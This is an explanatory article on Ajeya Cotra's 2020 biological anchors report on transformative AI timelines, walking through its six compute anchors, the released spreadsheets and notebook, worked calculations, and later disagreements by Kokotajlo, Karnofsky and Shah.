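# The open spreadsheets and notebooks of the 2020 biological anchors report on AI timelines

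## The 2020 report and the files released with it

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra on when an AI developer might be able to afford the computation needed to train a very powerful AI model. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose causes include reducing risks from advanced AI. She released the report with its spreadsheets and program code, which anyone could open, copy and rerun with different numbers.

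Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Cotra described it as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster, so that it doubled every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

### The question and the release

Cotra set out to estimate when a developer could first pay to train a single "transformative model", not when TAI will exist. A transformative model is one that would bring about the transition if people ran many copies of it. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour, over a very large set of examples. The computation this takes is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic.

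Cotra used the date when enough computation would become affordable as a proxy for the date when TAI would arrive. She told Filan that TAI could come sooner if a group of specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, had the same effect before any single model could. It could come later if developers could afford the computation but lacked the data or the training environments. Her estimates for the two dates also differed. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a later post about a forecasting tournament, her central model gave a probability of about 46% that the computation would be attainable by 2050, while her median for TAI itself was 2050.

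The research group Epoch AI, in a 2022 visual guide to the report, explains the focus on computation by pointing to the history of deep learning, where many methods had been around for decades but became competitive only once researchers had more computing power. Computation also has a unit of measurement, unlike "data" and "algorithms".

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra for the report, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of TAI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy was already making grants on that assumption, so a forecast had a practical use. Cotra told Filan that a good case for TAI within ten or twenty years would justify spending more on AI risk and making narrower bets about which institutions and kinds of model would matter. If she had found no plausible route to TAI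 within thirty years, slower projects, such as work with high school students, would have looked better by comparison.

On 18 September 2020 Cotra published a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, with a link to a Google Drive folder. She asked for feedback and warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" because she had written most of the text before July and had not yet worked in all the comments she had received since. She also asked readers not to share the report in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors. The report's front matter contains a similar request and her reasons for publishing an unfinished draft. One reason was to allow follow-on work outside Open Philanthropy, so she planned from the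 start for other people to reuse the files.

### What was in the folder

The report came as four Google Docs, to make it load faster. The files that do the calculating sat beside it.

| File | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Report, Part 1 | Framework, definitions, and an estimate of how much computation a transformative model needs in order to run |
| Report, Part 2 | How much training data such a model needs |
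| Report, Part 3 | The six biological anchors and the weight on each |
| Report, Part 4 | When the computation becomes affordable; replies to objections |
| Python notebook, *Biological anchor hypotheses for 2020 training computation requirements* | Builds the probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train TAI with the methods of 2020 |
| Template spreadsheet, *When required computation may be affordable* | Combines that distribution with trends in prices, spending and algorithms to give a probability for each year |
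| Best guess, aggressive and conservative spreadsheets | Cotra's own three forecasts: a central one, one with early dates and one with late dates |
| Spreadsheet, *Extrapolations of data and compute to train models* | Supporting figures on past training runs, and a small calculator for horizon length |
| Python notebook, *Compute price trends* | Supporting analysis of what computation costs |
| Appendices and a folder of figures | Background to the text, and the charts |

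The notebook runs in Colab, Google's service for running Python in a web browser, so readers can change it without installing anything. The research organisation Ought worked with Cotra to connect the notebook to Elicit, which was then Ought's forecasting platform. Users could look up other people's forecasts for the same inputs while choosing their own.

Readers who disagree with the report about how hard TAI is to train can change the notebook, or shift and reweight its results in the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet alone is enough for changing assumptions about prices or budgets.

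### The six anchors

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra based her estimates on the one working example of general intelligence she had, the human brain. She counted, in several ways, the computation that went into producing it. Each count gives an anchor, a hypothesis about how much computation training TAI would take with 2020 methods. She wrote the amounts in powers of ten, so 1e28 means a 1 followed by 28 zeros. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM.

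| Anchor | In plain words | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon neural network | A model somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | A model that runs on as much computation, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
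| Medium horizon neural network | The larger-than-brain model, with feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon neural network | The larger-than-brain model, with feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. The other 10% is Cotra's probability that even the evolution anchor is too low.

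All six depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which Cotra took from her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires roughly once a second, and each firing counts as something like one to ten FLOP. This gives a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second, with an uncertainty of a couple of orders of magnitude.

For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied that rate by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which gives 1e24 FLOP. This is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, in 2019. Cotra thought it was far too low, because existing models needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about a hundred human lifetimes of text. She therefore raised the median by a factor of 1,000, to 1e27 FLOP, an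 adjustment she described as somewhat arbitrary.

The last step up to 1e28 comes from an argument about markets. If AlphaStar's budget were enough to train TAI, some company would presumably have done it already. Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to roughly zero. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. She applied the same adjustment to every anchor. It removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short horizon distribution, and had little effect on the rest.

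The evolution anchor uses a cruder calculation. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor performed about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 1e21 such creatures were alive at any moment over 1e16 seconds. Multiplying these gives 1e41 FLOP. She believed that engineers could beat natural selection, for instance with smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness, but she did not lower the median, partly because she might have undercounted computation elsewhere, such as in the chemistry of very simple early animals.

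### How a neural network anchor is built

The three neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight. All three use the same method, which starts with the size of the model.

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a reader of text. The factor of ten combines two adjustments. She lowered the figure by about one order of magnitude because a model could be somewhat less capable than a person and still be transformative, and raised it by a couple of orders of magnitude because human designs tend to be that much less efficient than biological ones.

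Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. In ordinary neural networks, computation per second and parameter count grow together. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, based on the ratios in existing networks. This implies 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

More parameters need more training examples. From theory and from past training runs, Cotra estimated that the number of examples grows as the parameter count to the power 0.8, a little more slowly than in proportion. What each example costs depends on the horizon length: how long the model must act, in subjective time, before anyone can tell how well it did. Putting the pieces together gives

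training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H the horizon length in subjective seconds, P the number of parameters and K a constant.

Model size enters this formula twice, because F and P both rise in proportion to the size of the model, N. The total grows as N × N^0.8, or N^1.8. Training a model ten times larger takes about 63 times as much compute, which Cotra rounds to 2 OOMs, while a horizon ten times longer takes exactly ten times as much. An error of one OOM in the estimate for the brain therefore shifts the total by 1.8 OOMs, compared with one OOM for the same error in the horizon.

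Cotra works through a small example of a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, training the model takes about 6.5e10 examples and 2e25 FLOP. (The printed calculation shows 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but its result is correct only with 3e9.) At an optimistic 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the training run would cost $200 million, which in her view explained why nobody had done it.

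The same arithmetic for the full-sized model, with a horizon of 32 seconds, gives about 2e32 FLOP, roughly twenty times the published short horizon median of 1e31. Anyone checking the anchors by hand should expect such gaps, because the notebook uses a probability distribution for each input, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the input medians.

### Horizon length

The three neural network anchors differ only in horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the possible lengths into bands of three orders of magnitude each: one second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about 12 days, and 12 days to about 32 years. She explained horizon length to Filan as a question of what counts as one data point. For a language model, it may be a single word, predicted well or badly. For a StarCraft player, it may be a ten-minute game, and for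 an animal under natural selection, it is the years it takes to find out whether the animal reproduces.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly machines learned. Professional players train for a few years to master StarCraft, whereas AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. A model that transformed the economy would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and she doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand. They would have to train a model to be a good learner, which is known as meta-learning. Evolution did something similar with animals, and each round of feedback took a generation, typically months or years.

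But Cotra also listed several ways researchers might get by with quicker feedback. People can reward a good intermediate step without waiting for the final outcome. Long tasks may also break down into short ones. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a model that learns only to write a good next sentence for a half-finished essay, and can then produce a whole essay by repeating the step. Some researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training, in which case the horizon would be very short.

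A real task would mix skills of different lengths, and the extrapolations spreadsheet includes a calculator for the effective horizon of such a mix. The user picks a share, *q*, of the training data to assign to the shortest skills. The same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills a billion seconds long. With *q* at 0.2 the effective horizon is about 4.4 subjective years, and with *q* at 0.8 it is 15 minutes. Changing this one guess can move a user from the long horizon anchor to the short one, a difference of 7 orders of magnitude in the median requirement.

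The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of one to 32 years, but only 7.5e8 parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a model that does so much computation with so few parameters. She found the anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how many long training examples an ordinary network would need.

### Where the weights came from

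No formula produced the weights. Cotra began at the expensive end, with a 90% probability that the evolution anchor or something cheaper would be enough, and noted that 75% would also be defensible. She put 80% on the long horizon anchor or something cheaper. Within that, the medium horizon anchor got the largest share, because she expected the shortcuts to bring horizons down from months to hours or days more readily than to seconds. The lifetime anchor got the smallest, since it fitted badly both with the market argument and with how much data models were using. (Epoch AI's guide has the short and long horizon weights the wrong way round, at 15% and 20%.)

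She described this step to Filan as the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of the criticism she had received by then was about it. As a check, she had tried giving all the anchors equal weight. This gave a similar probability of reaching the requirement within thirty years, but quite different probabilities for the first five and ten years.

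## How the spreadsheet and notebook turn assumptions into a date

The notebook estimates how much computation training would require with 2020 methods, and the spreadsheet converts that estimate into dates. For each year, the spreadsheet calculates how much computation a developer could afford, lowers the requirement to account for better algorithms, and compares the two. Apart from the distributions that come from the notebook, a reader can check the spreadsheet's arithmetic with a pocket calculator.

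### What the notebook calculates

The notebook builds a probability distribution for each anchor. For the three neural network anchors, it uses the training formula F × H × K × P^0.8 with a range of values for each quantity, including the exponent. This is equivalent to drawing a random value for each quantity, applying the formula, and repeating this thousands of times.

F, the model's computation per subjective second, has a distribution centred on 1e16 FLOP. The parameter count P has a distribution of the same shape, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30. Cotra based this gap on two ranges. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run of an input through the network). She expected a transformative model to need between 0.1 and 10 passes per second, because synapses fire 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four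 words a second, and human reaction times are between 100 and 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Her figure of about 30 is somewhat above the middle of that range because researchers would try to keep parameter counts low to need less data.

Horizon length, H, is log-uniform within each band, so every factor of ten in the band is equally likely. The medians are 32 seconds for the short band, 8.8 hours for the medium band and about one year for the long band. The long band should start at 12 days. Part 3 gives 8.8 hours, which must be a mistake, because it fits neither the stated median of a year nor the stated width of three orders of magnitude.

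The other anchors need fewer steps:

- For the lifetime anchor, the upward adjustment of 1,000 is only a median. The adjustment has a standard deviation of 5 OOMs and a long tail towards larger requirements.
- For the evolution anchor, the adjustment has a median of 1 and the same standard deviation, but its long tail runs towards smaller requirements, in case engineers do beat natural selection.
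- The genome anchor has a narrower distribution than the neural network anchors, mainly because the number of bytes in the genome is much less uncertain than the brain's computing power.

The notebook then applies the market adjustment, which fades out between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP. At 1e25 FLOP, the midpoint in orders of magnitude, it removes half of the probability. The code then rescales each distribution to total 100%, so the result doesn't show how much probability was removed. Cotra allowed for this loss by hand when she chose the anchor weights. A reader who greatly lowers an anchor's compute requirement needs to make the same correction, or the anchor will keep its full weight even though the adjustment has removed most of its distribution.

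The notebook also charts all the anchors combined, with a block for the 10% probability that no anchor is high enough. The block sits at an arbitrary point to the right of the evolution anchor. It is only a visual aid and doesn't affect the dates.

Ought connected this Python model to Elicit, where users could see other people's forecasts. Many of the inputs are judgements, so this helped users check whether their own numbers were unusual. The connection depended on an outside service, but the rest of the model is ordinary code. Marius Hobbhahn modified that code about two years after the release for his post *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. Colab updates its Python packages over time, so the original notebook, unlike the spreadsheet, may need repairs before it runs today.

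### The rows for prices and budgets

The notebook's results are stored in a separate tab of the spreadsheet, referred to on the input sheet as the "imported distribution". Readers who change the notebook have to import the new results before any date changes. The rest of the calculation starts from the input sheet, whose first rows cover what a developer can afford.

| Input | Value in the template |
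|---|---|
| Period | 2025 to 2100 |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 1e24 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion, in 2020 dollars |
| Doubling time of that spending | 2 years |
| Upper limit on spending for one run | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Growth of that GDP | 3% a year |

The template's price and budget rows already contain Cotra's central estimates, but its anchor rows contain neutral placeholders, such as a weight of 1 for each of the six anchors. The date it produces is therefore not her forecast.

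**FLOP per dollar.** AlphaStar's training run took about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, or 1e17 FLOP per dollar. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, it halves twice between 2020 and 2025, which gives the 4e17 in the sheet. Cotra assumed that a training run achieves about a third of its chips' theoretical maximum performance. The ceiling of 1e24 is 2.5 million times the 2025 value, and prices would reach it around 2078 at the stated pace. Cotra had little confidence in this number.

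**Spending.** AlphaStar was the most expensive run in a published paper when Cotra made her estimate, and she guessed that companies had spent $2 million to $8 million on unpublished ones. Spending would have to grow very fast to reach $1 billion by 2025. She expected it to do so and then grow more slowly, so the sheet starts in 2025 instead of 2020. She based the early increase on *AI and Compute*, an OpenAI analysis of how quickly training runs had been growing. Epoch AI later found that analysis too aggressive, with signs that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it.

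Cotra based the two-year doubling time for spending on how much large companies could raise. The leading technology companies each had around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more, so she thought one of them might spend a few hundred billion dollars on a single training run by 2040. Doubling $1 billion every two years gives $181 billion in 2040. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a later comparison of her inputs with those of tournament forecasters, gives her doubling time as 2.5 years, but the template and Epoch AI's guide both use 2 years.

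Cotra based her limit on spending for a training run on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government can spend about 0.75% of GDP a year on one project for four years. She rounded this up to 1% for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total, because TAI would be worth more economically and strategically. She assumed that the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% of GDP for the run. In the United States, that was about $233 billion in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. If GDP grows 3% a year, spending that doubles every two years reaches the limit in about 2042.

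### The rows for the anchors

Each anchor has its own column, in which the user makes four entries.

The first row is a shift in orders of magnitude (OOMs). An entry of −1 divides the compute requirement in the imported distribution by ten, and +1 multiplies it by ten. The shift applies in 2025, when the sheet starts counting halvings of the requirement from algorithmic progress. A shift of 0 therefore keeps the 2025 requirement the same as in 2020, which leaves out five years of progress. To include those years at a halving time of three years, a user would enter −0.5.

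The second entry is the anchor weight. The weights do not have to add up to 1, because the sheet rescales them. For example, six weights of 1 become 17% each. Two more rows give the probability that even the evolution anchor is too low, at the start and end of the period. In Part 3, Cotra assumes that TAI would not arrive this century in that case, and calls this somewhat conservative. The end-of-period row makes the assumption less strict by allowing for a breakthrough that makes an otherwise infeasible model trainable. A later copy of her best guess sheet has 10% for 2025 and 3% for 2100, so the combined probability of the six anchors rises from 90% to 97%.

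The last two entries are the halving time of requirements and the maximum improvement. Cotra's best-guess values are below. The final column, calculated from those values, gives the year in which steady halving from 2025 would reach the maximum improvement.

| Anchor | Halving time | Maximum improvement | Used up by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2048 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2045 |
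| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2055 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2045 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2052 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2058 |

Her main evidence on halving times was OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* study of image recognition. Researchers in 2019 could match the performance of AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. Over two decades, better software had also halved the computation needed for a standard kind of optimisation problem every 13 months.

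Cotra used slower rates than either. Researchers working on image recognition can measure their progress on the exact task they want to train with less compute. Nobody can do that for a transformative model until somebody has trained one, so improvements have to carry over from other tasks. A transformative model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language, before the compute needed to train it halves.

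She gave the anchors that require more compute shorter halving times and more room for improvement, because she thought a very inefficient method leaves more to fix. This narrows the gap between the anchors over time. The long horizon median starts 7 orders of magnitude above the short horizon median and ends about 5 above it.

The maximum improvement matters as much as the halving time. With a shorter halving time, progress reaches the maximum earlier, but the total is no larger. The template sets the maximum to 0, which by the row's definition means no improvement, so users have to fill it in too.

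### From the inputs to a probability

For a year *t*, with *n* = *t* − 2025, the best guess inputs give:

FLOP per dollar = the smaller of 4e17 × 2^(n/2.5) and 1e24

spending = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^(n/2) and 1% of GDP

affordable compute = FLOP per dollar × spending

For an anchor with halving time *h* and a maximum improvement of *m* OOMs:

requirement = requirement in 2025 × the larger of 2^(−n/h) and 10^(−m)

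The last formula applies to the whole distribution, which slides towards cheaper values without changing shape. The sheet then finds how much of each anchor's distribution lies below affordable compute, and adds up the results:

probability by year *t* = sum over the anchors of (anchor's probability × share of its distribution below affordable compute)

These formulas simplify the sheet by letting each trend run at full speed until it hits its limit and stops. Cotra mostly used S-shaped curves on a logarithmic scale, which slow down as they approach the limit, so the simple formulas will tend to give dates that are a little early.

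The spreadsheet uses a single number for affordable compute in each year, and single numbers for the halving and doubling times behind it. The only distributions in the calculation come from the notebook, so the spread of dates in the output comes from uncertainty about the 2020 training requirement. A user who is unsure whether prices halve every two years or every four cannot enter a range and has to run the sheet once with each value. Cotra does this with her aggressive and conservative settings. Hobbhahn thought the rates should ideally be distributions that change over time.

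The relative weights of the anchors are fixed in the same way. Cotra expected researchers to get better at avoiding long horizons, and thought they were more likely to have cut horizons to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She noted that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable in later years, but the sheet has no row for this.

### A worked example: the short horizon anchor

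In 2025 a developer can spend $1 billion at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4e26 FLOP. The short horizon anchor's median requirement is 1e31 FLOP, 25,000 times more.

Three trends close this gap. Prices halve every 2.5 years, which contributes 0.4 doublings a year. Spending doubles every two years, contributing 0.5, and the requirement halves every three years, contributing 0.33. Together they give 1.23 doublings a year, so the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.4 each year. The gap is a factor of 25,000, or 14.6 doublings, which takes 11.8 years to close at that rate. The median requirement therefore becomes affordable in late 2036.

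| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable compute (FLOP) | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0e17 | $1 billion | 4.0e26 | 1.0e31 |
| 2030 | 1.6e18 | $5.7 billion | 9.1e27 | 3.1e30 |
| 2035 | 6.4e18 | $32 billion | 2.0e29 | 9.9e29 |
| 2037 | 1.1e19 | $64 billion | 7.1e29 | 6.3e29 |
| 2040 | 2.6e19 | $181 billion | 4.6e30 | 3.1e29 |

None of the limits has any effect by then. Spending is about $61 billion, well below 1% of GDP, and the requirement has fallen by only 1.2 of the maximum 2 orders of magnitude.

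If the halvings were counted from 2020, the requirement would fall to 3e30 FLOP by 2025 and the crossing would come in mid-2035. With a spending doubling time of 2.5 years, the figure in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, the crossing would come in late 2037. Either change moves the date by only about a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's later review of the forecast, found that the yearly growth rate was too low, which was a larger problem.

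At the crossing, half of this anchor's distribution lies below affordable compute, which means a 50% chance under this anchor that TAI is affordable. The anchor has a weight of 20%, so it adds 10 percentage points to the total probability. As affordable compute continues to grow, it exceeds the other half of the distribution too.

### The other five anchors

The same method gives a crossing date for each anchor. Later dates take more steps to calculate because one or more of the trends has reached its limit by then. The dates below come from the simple formulas with Cotra's best-guess inputs.

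| Anchor | Weight | Gap in 2025 | Median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 25 times | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25,000 times | 2037 |
| Genome | 10% | 7.5 million times | 2044 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 75 million times | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 250 billion times | 2062 |
| Evolution | 10% | 250 trillion times | 2077 |

The medium horizon anchor starts with a compute requirement ten times that of the genome anchor, but available compute reaches both requirements in the same year because the medium horizon requirement halves every two years and the genome requirement every three.

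The 18 years between the medium and long horizon crossings come partly from the limits on spending and algorithmic improvement. Affordable compute grows by a factor of 1.9 a year until about 2042, when spending reaches 1% of GDP. After that, spending can grow by only 3% a year, and growth in affordable compute slows to a factor of 1.4 a year. In 2052, algorithmic improvement for the long horizon anchor reaches its limit of 4 orders of magnitude, and from then on only cheaper hardware and economic growth reduce the gap between required and affordable compute.

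As a result, the same disagreement about the requirement has very different effects at different dates. Raising the requirement tenfold delays the crossing by 2.7 years for the short horizon anchor and by 7.5 years for the long horizon anchor.

Under the simple formulas, a developer can afford about 2e36 FLOP by 2100. The evolution anchor's median requirement has fallen to 1e36 FLOP by then, so this anchor adds roughly half its weight to the total probability. Most of the probability that is still missing in 2100 comes from the rest of the evolution anchor, the upper part of the long horizon distribution, and the case in which no anchor is high enough.

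### The three published settings

Cotra published a filled-in spreadsheet for each of her three settings. In Part 4 she used them to give a central estimate and a range she thought someone could reasonably defend.

| Setting | Probability by 2036 | Probability by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | 2040 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | 2090 |

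These are her stated conclusions about TAI, some of which she rounded. According to Epoch AI, the best guess calculation itself gives about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Hobbhahn's table puts the 10% point in 2032 and the 75% point in about 2085. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives 46% for 2050. Small differences like these are to be expected when people read values off the same curve.

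The curve rises by 40 percentage points in the two decades after 2031, then by another 25 over more than three decades. The limits on spending, algorithms and hardware cause much of this flattening. Without them, the gap would keep closing at the earlier pace.

Cotra moved the median from 2052 to 2050 for two reasons. First, she wanted a round number, to avoid suggesting more precision than the estimate has. Second, she thought the calculation would overestimate the probability of TAI in the near term, because regulation, a shortage of suitable data or some other obstacle could hold up a developer who had enough computation. She thought it would underestimate the probability in the long term, because researchers would have had time to find cheaper routes than scaling up the methods of 2020. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancelled out around the middle.

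Other writers rounded the results again, including Karnofsky, who summarised them as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Some early summaries give the conservative median as 2080 instead of 2090, probably because Cotra was still revising the draft.

Cotra did not attach a probability to either the aggressive or the conservative setting, so a reader cannot average their dates, 2040 and 2090, or treat them as the ends of a confidence interval. Each setting also differs from the best guess in several inputs at once, so the dates do not show which input matters most.

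One of the changes is to spending on the largest training run in 2025, which is $1 billion in the best guess and $300 million in the conservative setting. Making only this change in the short horizon example delays the crossing by 1.4 years. It also delays the point at which spending reaches 1% of GDP from about 2042 to about 2046. After that point, the starting budget has no effect on how much a developer can spend. Most of the four decades between the best guess and conservative medians must therefore come from other inputs.

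## Daniel Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and the dispute over adjustable inputs

Early readers who tried their own numbers changed several inputs at once, as Cotra did in her alternative settings. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, got the result furthest from hers. He recalls going through the spreadsheet, thinking about each input, and changing it to what he believed was right. His median was about 2030, two decades before hers.

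Kokotajlo told this story in an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December, Yudkowsky (2025) had asked for corrections to his account of how Open Philanthropy's views on timelines influenced its grants. The discussion soon turned to whether a model that can produce either 2030 or 2050 is informative.

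### What it takes to move the median to 2030

Kokotajlo did not list the values he entered, but the formulas show how large the changes must have been. With Cotra's best-guess prices and budgets, a developer in 2030 can buy about 9e27 FLOP. For 2030 to be the median, half of the probability must lie below that amount after algorithmic progress has lowered the requirement. The middle of Cotra's distribution is near the medium horizon anchor's 3e34 FLOP, which is more than six orders of magnitude higher.

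The table shows some ways to close that gap. Prices and budgets stay at the best guess throughout. Every row after the first also sets to zero the chance that all the anchors are too low.

| Change to the best guess | Median |
|---|---|
| None | 2052 |
| All weight on the short horizon anchor | Late 2036 |
| All weight on the short horizon anchor, with its requirement 2.5 OOMs lower | 2030 |
| All weight on the short horizon anchor, with its requirement halving every year since 2020 | 2030 |
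| All weight on the lifetime anchor | 2029 |

Reweighting accounts for most of the shift, bringing the median forward by about 15 years before the user changes the requirement itself. After that, quite different beliefs can lead to the same year. One user might think a transformative model can be much smaller than Cotra assumed, while another accepts her model size but expects algorithms to improve three times as fast. Their medians match, but they would disagree about what to expect from next year's models.

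Kokotajlo seems to have changed mainly the weights. In an exchange with Karnofsky in late 2021, he wrote that his timelines came from Cotra's model with different weights on the anchors. He attributed the difference to how he read the evidence on scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with size and training) and on transfer learning, in which a model trained on one task gets better at another.

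### Kokotajlo's case for a lower requirement

In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines but disagreed with its central input. He argued that the distribution over the 2020 training requirement should sit "substantially to the left", at smaller amounts of computation, and worried that the requirement might fall faster than Cotra projected.

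He also wanted to forecast a different event, the "point of no return", after which people can do much less to prevent a bad outcome from AI. He expected this to come before TAI, perhaps by a few years and perhaps by seconds. A model could bring it about without transforming the economy, so its requirement could also be lower. Comparing his dates with Cotra's therefore requires some care.

In his review, Kokotajlo praised the same flexibility that Yudkowsky later attacked. He thought the framework made very few assumptions. Someone who believes that data is the bottleneck can still use it, he wrote, by putting much of the requirement distribution at very high values and replacing the rate of algorithmic progress with a rate of improvement in data gathering. He therefore objected to averaging Cotra's date with dates from other methods. He thought everyone should instead start from a variation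 on her model and adjust it for whatever it left out.

His essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) turns the dispute about the requirement into a thought experiment. Kokotajlo asks what researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation, and how likely it is that some of it would be transformative. That probability corresponds to the share of the model's 2020 requirement distribution that lies below a given amount of computation. Twelve orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's training run is 1e35 FLOP, which is higher than the medians of four of Cotra's six anchors. Her weights put roughly half of the probability below it. A reader who thinks that much computation would almost certainly be enough has to move a good deal of probability to lower values.

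Kokotajlo offered five examples of what people might build:

- OmegaStar, a vastly enlarged AlphaStar trained on many games and on text.
- Amp(GPT-7), a scaled-up GPT-3 whose copies work together in an organisation that an automated search has designed.
- Crystal Nights, a simulation of evolution.
- Skunkworks, which combines detailed engineering simulations with an automated search through designs.
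- Neuromorph, a model based on brain scans, with a search to fill in what the scans miss.

Kokotajlo hoped that readers would argue about whether each one would work, and whether a version with six extra orders of magnitude would do nearly as well. Using the smaller figure makes the date much earlier. A requirement of 1e29 FLOP becomes affordable in about 2031 with the short horizon anchor's rate of algorithmic progress, while 1e35 FLOP does not become affordable until the late 2040s, even with the medium horizon anchor's faster progress.

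One critic replied that the examples describe the inputs but say little about the results. Skunkworks devotes six orders of magnitude of computation to better simulations and six to the search, which shows only that engineers would find more computation useful. The complaint seems fair. The essay defines the disagreement precisely but leaves readers to estimate the probability themselves.

Kokotajlo gave probabilities in his exchange with Karnofsky. He asked what could lead to a point of no return by about 2030 if hardware, algorithms and spending had followed Cotra's projections and the scaling laws had held.

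| Route | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| A dangerous task, such as speeding up AI research, needs only short horizons | 65% |
| A fairly small model learns such a task with medium horizons | 20% |
| A brain-sized model trained on short tasks generalises to a dangerous one | 60% |
| Groups of such models divide a dangerous task into short ones | 25% |
| A new method makes long-horizon training much cheaper | 33% |
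| Scaling up EfficientZero, a game-playing system, is enough | 20% |

He described the numbers as off the cuff and put the total at about 80%. If the routes were independent, the total would be 95%, so he allowed for some overlap. He then lowered his overall forecast because the conditions might not hold, and out of deference to Cotra and others.

Karnofsky thought the individual probabilities were too high and pointed out that the routes were not independent. He also objected to Kokotajlo's use of EfficientZero, a system that had learned Atari games from about two hours of play. Kokotajlo had calculated that a run with 100 million times more computation could give a larger version 22 years of experience. Karnofsky answered that EfficientZero saves on data by simulating many extra examples, so it does not save on computation. Kokotajlo agreed that he needed to think about it more.

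Four of the six routes give reasons to doubt that a developer must train on long horizons, and together they support the short horizon anchor. That anchor alone gives a median in the mid-2030s, as the table of medians shows. A median of 2030 requires a further change, such as a smaller model or faster algorithms, and the exchange with Karnofsky contains much less support for such a change.

### Two readers who ended up later

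Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised Cotra's report in issue 121 of his Alignment Newsletter on 14 October 2020. For his own forecast, he used a quantitative model and adjusted the result slightly for factors the model left out. He started from a mixture of short and medium horizon lengths.

Shah later moved to a median of roughly 2045. He had become more confident that short horizons would be enough, which a user can enter by changing the anchor weights. He also expected people to find ways to get value from very many runs of a less capable model, so the model could be smaller than the brain. His third reason was that AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. The spreadsheet has no row for this, although a user can imitate it with a shorter halving time. Against these reasons, he decided that he had given too little weight to regulation and to the difficulty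 of making models robust, which also have no row in the spreadsheet.

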